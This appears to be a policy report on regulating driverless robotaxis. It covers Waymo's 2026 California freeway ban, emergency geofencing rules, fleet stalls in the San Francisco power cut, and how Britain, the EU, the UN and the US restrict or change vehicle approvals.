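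Waymo gave two possible causes in the recall report. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. The first problem requires better perception. But if a car recognises the cones and still steers between them to avoid a fast vehicle behind it, the fault is in its planning, which better cameras won't fix.

Much of the summer remedy also depended on the car detecting that a construction zone might be there, because only then could it give the zone more weight or slow down inside it. If the car still failed to recognise an unusual layout of cones, several of the new safeguards would fail together. The closure data did not depend on detection, but they covered only planned work.

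Remote assistance is in principle a separate safeguard, but it takes time and relies on someone noticing the problem. SFist's (2026) report on the May pause quotes a passenger who felt "utterly helpless" during a freeway ride. The passenger also posted a video that reportedly showed a remote operator taking over before the trouble began. If so, the operator did not prevent the trouble and might have contributed to it.

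The traffic break differed from the cones but may have exposed a related weakness. In both cases, a lane that was open on the map had been closed, either by cones or by a patrol car. The summer software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described that improvement as applying when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It may therefore not apply to a rolling traffic break on an otherwise ordinary freeway.

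### What kept running

The November order removed one type of road from Waymo's permitted domain but did not change the approved area, which had grown a year earlier. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that before the expansion the company was limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San José in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south. Waymo could still carry passengers on surface streets throughout its service area, though a trip from Los Angeles to Anaheim takes much longer that way. The company said its surface-street service provided more than half a million trips a week.

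The order applied only to driverless vehicles, so it also allowed freeway tests with a human driver. Waymo told Paoletto that it would continue testing on highways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car. In practice, the DMV had required a driver on freeways and barred the commercial driverless service from them. Testing with a driver lets Waymo collect evidence for its return.

One of the November recalls concerned how Waymo's cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The freeway order did not cover this problem, since officers do this mostly at junctions on surface streets, where the cars were still carrying passengers. The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo had already deployed an update for the defect. If the update works, there was little reason to halt the city service, but the summer recall shows why someone should check that it does.

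### What Waymo has to show

Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove to the DMV that they recognise and react safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" they are designed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*. The DMV will review the corrective measures and keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies or if new information shows that freeway driving is still an imminent hazard.

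This goes well beyond the Burlingame closure. That makes sense, because cars that had learned to handle one pattern of cones could still misread a crash scene after being allowed back. But "other roadway situations" has no clear limit, and the DMV has not published a pass mark or a minimum number of tests. Waymo could prepare extensive evidence without knowing whether it was enough, and a lenient official could accept very little.

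A convincing file would contain the test results missing from the summer recall report. The tests would replay every entry into a closed lane and include closures the engineers had not seen before. Some should also put another hazard beside the cones, such as a vehicle merging at speed, because a conflict between the two may have caused the spring entries. To test traffic breaks, the highway patrol could stage several on a closed road with its own vehicles.

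### Waymo's record and its reply

Waymo points out that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. Potter reports that the company also called them "largely isolated incidents" and claims to have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. In May, Waymo told SFist that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

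These figures are relevant, since they suggest that the service as a whole may prevent many injuries. But they are weak evidence about the DMV's specific concern, because crash statistics leave out cases where a robotaxi speeds past a work crew without hitting anyone. The overall rates also combine freeways with city streets, where the DMV had not questioned Waymo's driving.

The construction-zone figure is also easy to misread. If the fleet passed 10,000 zones a day during the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, it made about 380,000 passes. Waymo reported 13 entries into closed freeway areas in that time, or about one per 29,000 passes. But many of those zones must have been on ordinary streets, where closed lanes look different and traffic is slower. If only 1% were freeway closures, the rate would be about one entry per 290 closures. Waymo has not published the actual share.

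The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the word "isolated." Six cars made similar mistakes in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area on a single day, and three more near Burlingame after a recall intended to fix the problem. The mistakes may have happened at only a few sites, and repeated failures at one site distort a simple count. But three clusters in seven months suggest that the software had a weakness that a new arrangement of cones could expose again.

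### Was the freeway order proportionate?

The two cases differ most in how much the DMV stopped and why.

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier measure | Fleet halved at the DMV's request | Freeway driving restricted by the company |
| Time from incident to order | 22 days | 6 days |
| Main grounds | Unsafe operation and misrepresented information | Imminent hazard |
| What stopped in California | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
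| What could continue | Testing with a driver | Surface-street service, and freeway testing with a driver |
| Effect in other states | Company stopped all driverless service | Company stopped freeway rides |

A full suspension of Waymo would have been hard to justify. The known construction-zone entries that led to the order were on freeways, and the DMV did not publicly accuse the company of hiding anything. The cars can meet roadworks on city streets too, but at 65 mph a car has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and a worker on foot has less than half the time to get out of the way. Halting more than half a million weekly trips, some of them in other states that the DMV doesn't regulate, would have addressed a danger that nobody had shown to exist on city streets.

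The opposite objection is that the ban was too broad, since most miles of freeway have no roadworks. The DMV could have barred the cars only from stretches with a listed closure, or only at night, when crews often close lanes. But a list would miss unplanned work, and better closure data was already part of a remedy that failed. A night-time ban would not cover daytime closures or traffic breaks. Once Waymo can show which closures its cars handle, either rule might be a reasonable step towards lifting the restriction.

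The freeway ban may also have exposed other people to more risk by moving trips onto city streets, even if Waymo's cars drive well there. For human drivers, freeways are generally safer per mile than city streets, which have junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. The added risk is probably small over a short period, but it strengthens the case for deciding promptly once Waymo has submitted good evidence.

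The scope of the order was proportionate given the facts available in November, but its timing is easier to criticise. By 19 May, Waymo had reported 13 entries in two states within six weeks, and its first set of mitigations had not prevented the second group. Waymo had already stopped most of what an order limited to freeways would have stopped at that point, but such an order would have let the DMV examine the evidence before the cars went back.

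## Applying a new restriction to vehicles already on the road

Potter reports that the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November 2026. The amendment had no effect on the cars until Waymo turned it into instructions they could follow. Officials at a fire face the same problem with much less time, because they may need a street cleared within minutes while robotaxis are carrying passengers along it.

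### From the message to the car

If a building catches fire and the fire department wants robotaxis to keep away, the department's order has to pass through five steps.

1. An official sends each operator a message with the location and the expected duration.
2. The operator checks that the message is genuine and converts the location into a boundary on its map.
3. The operator's system sends the change to the cars and stops assigning trips through the area.
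4. Each car plans a new route. Cars outside the boundary go around it, and cars inside it leave.
5. Each car reports that it has received the change and, if it was inside, that it has left. The operator passes this on to the official.

The third step can take several forms, which differ in speed and in how much they depend on a working connection.

| Means | Speed | Cars affected | If the connection fails |
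|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch rule | Seconds to minutes | Cars waiting for their next trip | The car gets no new trips but finishes its present one |
| Map exclusion | Seconds to minutes | All connected cars, including those on a trip | A car that has the change keeps to it; a car that missed it drives on as before |
| Software update | Days to weeks | All cars that have installed it | The change stays in place once installed |
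| Remote stop | Seconds | One car or many | The command does not arrive |

A map exclusion suits most restrictions on where cars may drive, but making cars better at recognising cones requires new software. Waymo needed 13 days in June 2026 to update all its driverless cars. In an emergency, the operator would probably apply a map exclusion to the whole fleet and help any stuck cars individually.

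A new restriction is harder to apply to privately owned cars, because the manufacturer doesn't dispatch them and can't call them back to a depot. When the California DMV restricts a manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer must notify owners. It also must not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has the latest released updates. The manufacturer can therefore enforce a restriction on these cars if it includes the restriction in an update.

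A car that has lost its connection may keep driving under the old rules. The DMV requires driverless cars to have a redundant communications network, and the company must monitor the connection continuously and describe what happens if it fails. A stricter rule would make each car's permission to drive expire unless the operator renews it. With renewal every 10 minutes, no car could miss a new restriction for longer than that. But if the mobile network failed across a city, the whole fleet would pull over within 10 minutes. Renewal every several hours would be safer for a standing restriction such as a freeway ban.

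### California's two-minute rule

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California (dispatchers, police officers and other first responders) have been able to send operators an emergency geofencing message, which directs autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the operator must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message. The message must include an initial duration, which an official can extend.

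The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction. In announcing its April 2026 rules, the California DMV went further, stating that cars already inside the area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to a restriction or suspension. Neither the statute nor the rules set a deadline for cars to leave. Companies had objected that the DMV's draft definition of an "avoidance area" went beyond the statute, and the DMV changed it to match.

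The difference can matter at a fire, because a car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes. A car several blocks away when the message arrives could reach the scene before the company has to send anything. A second deadline would help, such as requiring the company to list any cars still inside after five minutes. An absolute deadline for leaving would be harder to defend, since a car may be stuck behind the fire engines.

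The message can also be vague. Officials may identify the location by coordinates, a street address, an intersection or any other customary means. A fire "at Grant and Sacramento" could mean the junction or the four surrounding blocks, so two companies could draw different boundaries from the same message. Sending a boundary that software can read directly would produce more consistent results. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's representative couldn't commit to this.

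The law requires a telephone line for problems with a particular car, answered by a person within 30 seconds. Each ordinary-sized driverless car must also have a voice device that lets an official beside it reach remote staff within 30 seconds. These staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. If the car has an override for someone at the scene, police and firefighters must have access to that override, which helps when the connection is down.

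Under the statute, the DMV can't renew, reinstate or widen a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the telephone, voice-device and override requirements. The statute leaves geofencing out of that certification, but the DMV's application rules include it.

### Inside the area with a passenger

A car inside the area when the message arrives has to leave, but the statute and the DMV's rules don't mention its passenger. If the passenger's destination is outside the area, the car can finish the trip by another route. If the destination is a building next to a fire, the car should normally take the passenger out of the area, explain why, and offer a safe place to get out.

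Letting passengers out immediately would empty the car sooner, but it could leave them on foot among smoke and emergency vehicles. Passengers also need a way to object, because one may be a parent on the way to collect a child from that street. The DMV already requires two-way communication for passengers if conditions endanger them or keep the car from working as intended, so remote staff could handle such cases.

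If a car's only way out runs past the burning building or over a fire hose, it should stay where it is and wait for instructions from an official at the scene. An order to leave therefore needs an exception for cars that can't leave safely, and remote staff should deal with those cars first.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers swerved around them, according to Fortune (2025).

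*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. This figure counts stoppages, an average of nearly two per car, although KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both describe it as about 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

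The cars that stayed put seriously disrupted the emergency response. One disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo before more crews could get in. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

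During a fire near Grant Avenue that evening, dispatchers sent the city's existing "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew on its way to the scene. At 5:53, a dispatcher was on hold with the company, trying to have the car removed. SFMTA reports an earlier failure in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls about such messages without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

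Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. A suspension stops new trips but leaves the cars on the street. Waymo had them pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If all 829 cars had parked at once, they would have needed about 5 kilometres of free kerb, assuming 6 metres per car.

### Why the backlog grew

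A cautious rule can bring most of a fleet to a standstill. Suppose 100 cars share 5 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day each car asks for help about once an hour, so an assistant is nearly always free. During a power cut, each car asks for help after every 5 minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 5 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes and stands still for 15 of them.

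Doubling the number of assistants would cut the standing time to 5 minutes. Changing the software so that a car asks only once every 30 minutes would almost eliminate the queue without extra staff. Waymo's first remedy was a similar software change that gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but it removes a human check, so the company has to show that the cars judge these junctions well without it.

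Waymo also revised its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time of the March hearing. The company would not tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

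The hotline needs its own staff and phone capacity. Otherwise the surge in requests from the cars will tie up people just when dispatchers most need to reach them.

### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police, reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Nine days later the cause was still unclear. When a car stops in the middle of a fast road, its passengers may be unsafe whether they stay inside or get out.

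Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near the Presidio in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. One car also caught fire after driving over a firework, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. The traffic jam came first, and the cars without power made it worse. A geofencing message can't move cars that are stuck in traffic or have no power, so an operator should keep its fleet away from a large event before the roads fill up.

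When many cars stop together, they also overwhelm the crews who retrieve them. If a crew takes 45 minutes per car, ten crews need about five hours to remove 62 cars. Even one stranded car can cause trouble in the wrong place. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move an autonomous vehicle stranded beside a grass fire near Redwood City, according to Senator Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*.

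Until recently, California law didn't require robotaxi companies to send anyone to the scene of an incident (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026, sets standards for remote operators and local incident technicians. Companies must also record staffing and response times and report them to regulators, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Thirty minutes is a long time for an ambulance crew to wait, but the penalty gives companies a reason to pay for enough retrieval crews.

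In July 2026, NHTSA told robotaxi companies to prevent their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a bill for national standards that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the same month.

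### Finish, leave, pull over or stop

A minimal risk condition lowers the risk only if the car stops in a suitable place. The best response to a new restriction depends on how urgent the danger is and what is around the car.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip | The order isn't urgent, such as shorter hours | The car keeps operating in conditions the order excludes |
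| Leave the area | The danger is local and the way out is clear | The route may be jammed or cross the emergency scene |
| Pull over | The car can't continue safely and there is room at the side | Many cars may need the same space, and some may block a hydrant or bus stop |
| Stop in lane | Moving would be more dangerous, or the car can't move | The car blocks traffic and others may hit it |

Stopping in lane is usually the worst way to respond to a fleet-wide order, because a single command could block hundreds of lanes at once. It is sometimes right for an individual vehicle. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023, for example, should have stayed where it was.

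When a freeway ban takes effect, a car already on the freeway should generally take the next suitable exit. At 65 mph, an exit 2 miles ahead is less than two minutes away, whereas stopping on the hard shoulder would leave the passenger beside fast traffic. If the fault could cause a crash before the car reaches the exit, the car should slow down or stop sooner. California's rules require a company under a restriction to cease "all further deployments" of the affected cars, but they don't mention trips already under way. The DMV could state in each order what cars in the middle of a trip should do.

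### Showing that the order took effect

California's law gives a company two minutes to instruct its cars to leave an area, but does not require it to confirm that they have left. The company can therefore meet the deadline while all of its cars are still there. The official at the scene needs to know where any remaining cars are.

Suppose an operator has 200 cars in a city, 12 of them inside the area. Three minutes after the message, 196 cars have confirmed the new boundary. The other four could all be on the burning street, so a report of "98% confirmed" isn't enough. A useful report would list every car still inside and every car that hasn't confirmed, with its last known position. The operator should then try to reach those cars by other means or send someone. The operator should also record any car that enters later, since a car can confirm a boundary and still cross it because of a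 mapping error.

To verify a standing restriction such as the freeway ban, the DMV would need location records showing that no driverless Waymo had used a freeway since 11 November. The routine mileage totals would not be enough. The records would also have to show whether a person was in the driver's seat, since Waymo may still test on freeways with one. A highway patrol officer who sees a Waymo on Route 101 would have to look inside to tell whether it is breaking the ban.

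As with reports of immobilised cars, the DMV can check these records against outside sightings. If police saw or a road camera filmed even one driverless car on a freeway, and it doesn't appear in the records, the DMV should investigate further.

Proof that the cars obeyed an order doesn't show that the order was sufficient. Waymo's cars may have kept to every earlier limit, but Paoletto reports that they still entered another closure in November.

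Cities want some of this information as well. SFMTA complained that it couldn't see how long each stoppage in December lasted or where it happened, because Waymo had claimed confidentiality for the detailed data it gave the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo may have a legitimate interest in hiding its depots or patterns of demand, but it has a weaker case for hiding when and where a car blocked a public street, since anyone there could have seen it.

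### Keeping false orders out

A forged geofencing message could empty a district of robotaxis, strand their passengers or push hundreds of cars onto neighbouring streets. A forged cancellation could be worse, since it might send cars back towards a fire. The DMV requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but the statute lets officials send geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods". Small fire departments can easily use such methods, but an ordinary phone call or text is easier to fake than a message from a verified account.

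The two-minute deadline leaves little time for checks, so the operator should do most of them in advance. After an official asks to begin sending messages, the operator has 30 business days to set up the channel. In that time it can confirm who the official is, what area they are responsible for, and how to call them back. Each message should then include proof of who sent it, and the operator should keep a record of the message.

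The strength of the check can depend on what the message does. An operator could act immediately on a request to avoid one block for an hour and verify it afterwards, because a mistake would do little harm. It should require a second confirmation before it pulls its vehicles out of half a city or lifts a restriction early. The duration in each message also limits the harm from a forgery, since the restriction lapses unless someone extends it.

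Checks that are too strict will block genuine orders, for instance when a fire captain from a neighbouring county takes over and isn't on the operator's list. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to take part in tabletop and on-road emergency exercises when local agencies request them. These exercises could include an unfamiliar official, a forged message and a failed connection, to help operators find such problems before a real fire.

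## How Britain, the European Union and other authorities change vehicle approvals

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same robotaxi in several countries, and its sensors start to miss pedestrians in rain heavier than 8 mm an hour. The California DMV could add a weather condition to the operator's permit. European Union countries approve the type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, Britain plans to license the vehicle and its operator separately, and the US federal government approves neither in advance. These differences determine who can keep the robotaxi off the road in heavy rain, and whether the same model has to stop in other countries too.

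### Britain's power to vary an authorisation

Part 1 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Each authorisation must name the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes this "self-driving test", so it defines the permitted domain. The minister can restrict or widen the authorisation by varying it, temporarily or permanently, and can also suspend or revoke it (the Act says "withdraw").

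The minister can make any of these changes if the company responsible for the vehicle agrees. Otherwise, the minister needs one of three grounds: someone has failed to meet a requirement of the authorisation, the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in every named location and circumstance. The third ground would apply to the robotaxi even if it drove perfectly in dry weather.

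Under the second ground, an infraction is anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person had been driving. Even one wrong turn into a bus lane could therefore be enough in law for a suspension, although a tribunal would probably find the suspension unreasonable.

The minister can also suspend or temporarily vary an authorisation on suspicion alone, provided that an enquiry follows. California generally has to find a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can issue an immediate order on safety grounds. British officials could bar the cars from driving in heavy rain after the first worrying reports and keep that restriction in place while they investigated. A suspension or variation based on suspicion must end when the enquiry does, apart from any time needed to act on its findings.

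A varied authorisation must be one that the minister could have granted from scratch. In the rain case, the minister could not rely on a "no heavy rain" condition, because a car that can't tell when rain becomes heavy would still be unsafe. The minister would have to exclude rain altogether, or require the operator to use weather forecasts to decide when to stop the cars.

### Notice, appeal and restoration in Britain

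The minister must normally tell the company about the planned change, give reasons and consider its reply. Under Schedule 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister decides how long this step lasts, whereas California's usual notice period is 30 days. In an urgent case, the minister can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation first and consider the company's reply afterwards. The change takes effect as soon as someone at the company could have read the notice, so the minister could in principle stop a fleet by email within minutes.

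The company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the minister. It can argue that the alleged breach or infraction never happened, that the minister got the facts about the car's abilities wrong, that the decision was unreasonable, or that officials made a procedural error. The robotaxi's maker could accept that its cars fail in rain heavier than 8 mm an hour and still challenge a ban on driving in any rain as unreasonable. California's hearing rules give companies less scope to make that argument, and a DMV official usually decides the case.

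A company appealing a measure based on suspicion can argue that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure faulty, but it can't appeal by disputing the facts. This makes sense while the facts are still under investigation. If the appeal succeeds, the tribunal can order the minister to undo the change or to reconsider it by a set date. The schedule has no provision for pausing a change during the appeal.

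The minister may lift a suspension or reverse a temporary variation at any time. The Act sets no deadline for this and no standard of proof, such as a test mileage. It requires the minister to make rules that reduce the chance of someone unknowingly using a vehicle outside its changed authorisation. Otherwise, the owner of a private car might set off in heavy rain without knowing that the car could no longer legally drive itself in those conditions.

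### A separate licence for the operator

Part 1 also lets the minister create licences for companies that oversee journeys in which nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle. The licensed operator is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The maker and the operator may be different companies, and officials can act against whichever one caused the problem.

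If the robotaxi's sensors miss pedestrians, officials could vary the vehicle's authorisation, which would restrict every operator that uses that type. If one operator ignores storm warnings or employs too few remote staff to help stranded cars, officials could suspend its licence while its competitors continued to run the same model. The Act permits this power but leaves the details to later regulations, which would have to include it.

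The minister could also take milder steps, using a compliance notice to make a company fix a problem by a set date or a redress notice to make it compensate road users. Regulations may tie the maximum fine to a company's turnover, so that a large company can't treat fines as a minor expense.

Besides requesting data, officials could require a company to produce documents or send staff to answer questions, including staff with no other connection to the United Kingdom. If the company refused, or the matter was too urgent to wait, officials could ask a justice of the peace for a warrant to search its premises and seize equipment. In a dispute like the one over Cruise's crash video, they could question the people at the meeting and copy the recording themselves.

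Giving false safety information or withholding safety information could lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company may also have to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence, that person commits it too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. These penalties give staff a strong personal reason to correct a misleading account, which a fine on the company may not.

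### What Britain has brought into force

Most of these powers are not yet in force. The official edition of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 12 June 2026, marks all of Part 1 as "prospective" and gives no starting date. The minister also can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles.

Permits for automated passenger services came first. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* reports that this part of the Act took effect on 15 May 2026, except for its section on civil sanctions. A permit lasts at most five years, and its holder must apply for renewal between six and two months before it expires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. The expiry date guarantees that each service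 will be reviewed again, a guarantee that California's permits lack.

Great Britain also kept its own version of a European Union rule on dangerous vehicles (see *Safeguard clauses*). Until Part 1 comes into force, officials who want to keep the robotaxi out of heavy rain would have to rely on the service permit or on general vehicle law such as this rule.

### Type approval in the European Union

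In type approval, a national authority assesses a vehicle design and approves every vehicle built to it. An approval from one member state is valid throughout the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

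The maker declares the operational design domain (ODD) and the top speed, and the approval certificate records both. The maker must show that the system creates no "unreasonable risk", which means no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The regulation lists heavy rain as an example of a critical scenario, so the robotaxi's maker should have dealt with it before approval.

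The European certificate form has entries for granting, extending, refusing and withdrawing an approval, but none for restricting or suspending one. An authority that wanted to exclude heavy rain would probably have to persuade the maker to declare a smaller operational design domain (ODD) and then issue a revised certificate. Britain could change the domain the law permits without changing the domain the car was designed for, whereas the European form combines the two.

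The European Union also limits how many such vehicles can reach the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that driverless vehicles entered the market under a scheme that allows up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In March 2026, the amendment lifted this limit only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis, and it reduces the harm that an undiscovered fault can do in a type's first years.

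### Reports after approval

Under the 2022 regulation, the maker must report problems on three schedules:

| Deadline | What the maker reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Without delay | Safety-critical occurrences | Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the European Commission |
| Within one month | Problems it must remedy, such as driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a minimal risk condition, or a newly found safety problem that made it modify the system | The same bodies |
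| Every year | All of these, plus cybersecurity, maintenance, misuse and other problems | The authority that granted the approval, which shares the report with the others |

Market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale. They should hear almost immediately if the robotaxi injures a pedestrian who needs medical help. But the definition of a critical occurrence requires a collision, so a near miss is non-critical even if the car stops a few centimetres from the pedestrian.

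Near misses in the rain could therefore stay out of the faster reports. If the declared ODD includes heavy rain, the car hasn't left it, and the one-month rule for newly found problems applies only once the maker modifies the system. A maker that was slow to modify the system might not have to mention the problem until its annual report. The same could happen with Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says caused no collisions near Burlingame.

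The annual report gives rates per hour or kilometre for the whole vehicle type, so a fault that appears only in storms or only at roadworks may not show up in the average. Authorities can ask for the underlying data, but they need a reason to look at driving in rain separately.

### What other European countries can do

Suppose the Netherlands approved the robotaxi and the crash happened in Spain. Spain can act in three ways without waiting for the Dutch authority.

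The first concerns the product. Article 52 of the EU's framework law on vehicle approval, *National procedures for dealing with vehicles, systems, components and separate technical units*, applies when a market surveillance authority finds a serious risk. The authority must require the company to correct the problem without delay. If the company does too little, or the risk requires rapid action, national authorities must take provisional measures, such as restricting sales and registrations or ordering a recall. A software change that makes the cars pull over in heavy rain could count as a correction.

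Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, these provisional measures must be proportionate, and the company must have at least ten days to comment unless the case is urgent. The company can then use the remedies available under national law. Once it shows that it has taken effective action, the authority must promptly withdraw or amend the measure. This gives the company a clearer way to get restrictions lifted than the British Act does.

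Spain can also challenge the approval itself. Under Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an authority that finds that an approval doesn't comply with the regulation must refuse to recognise it and notify the authority that granted it. Spain could use this article if the maker never properly tested the car in rain, but it would be harder to use if the Dutch authority followed every rule and the danger emerged later.

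Spain's traffic laws may offer the simplest solution. The 2022 regulation lets member states regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, and it doesn't require them to provide areas or routes. Spain could forbid driverless operation in heavy rain without changing the approval.

None of these steps automatically changes the Dutch approval, so the robotaxi could still drive through storms in Portugal. If national authorities disagree about a restrictive measure, the European Commission can decide on measures for the whole Union, but that takes longer than a local traffic order.

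### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations forum approved global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that use type approval, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected wait of about a month before the rules entered into force, which was too short for Regulation 185.

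Regulation 185 relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). After approval, the maker must keep monitoring its vehicles and report "critical and significant occurrences", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data, which would help investigators establish how hard it was raining and what the robotaxi detected.

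Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies a UN regulation accepts approvals that other countries grant under that regulation. This raises the question of what a country can do about a car it did not approve. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities in countries that accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that it covered only the authorities that grant approvals.

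An older text of the agreement gives the receiving country some protection against products that "do not conform to the approved types" (Article 4, as printed in the East German law gazette *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1976 Seite 311*, 1976). A country that finds such products must tell the country that granted the approval, which must correct the problem and inform the others. If road safety might be at risk, the country that found the products may ban their sale and use in its own territory.

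That wording fits a badly built car better than the robotaxi, which matches its approved design exactly but is unsafe because of that design. Countries have revised the agreement since, and the rules for automated driving are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVRS session* describes a proposal to give receiving authorities at least 30 days' notice before an approval that covers several territories. Industry groups opposed compulsory advance notice but were willing to share safety documents and lists of the territories where a system complies with the rules. Advance notice would let authorities in a rainy country question the evidence before the cars arrive, when narrowing the permitted domain would disrupt the maker least.

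### Recalls in place of approvals in the United States

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They can then sell the vehicles without NHTSA's approval. A vehicle that doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption, to which NHTSA can attach conditions. Other vehicles have no federal operating permission that could be restricted or suspended.

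NHTSA acts after the fact, through defect investigations and recalls. If the robotaxi's maker decides that the fault in heavy rain is a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must then offer a free remedy, which is largely its own choice. The maker could improve the software that detects pedestrians or program the cars to stop driving in heavy rain, which would have the same effect as a restriction.

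If the maker denies a defect, NHTSA has to investigate, which often takes months. It can order a recall only after the maker has had a chance to present its case, and the maker can contest the order in federal court. Even a recall doesn't generally forbid people to drive the affected vehicles before they are repaired. A company that operates its own robotaxis has good reason to stop them, as Waymo did on freeways in May 2026, but the public depends on the states for a quick and binding halt.

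A recall has the advantage over a state order of covering every affected car nationwide, even in states whose regulators have not noticed the problem.

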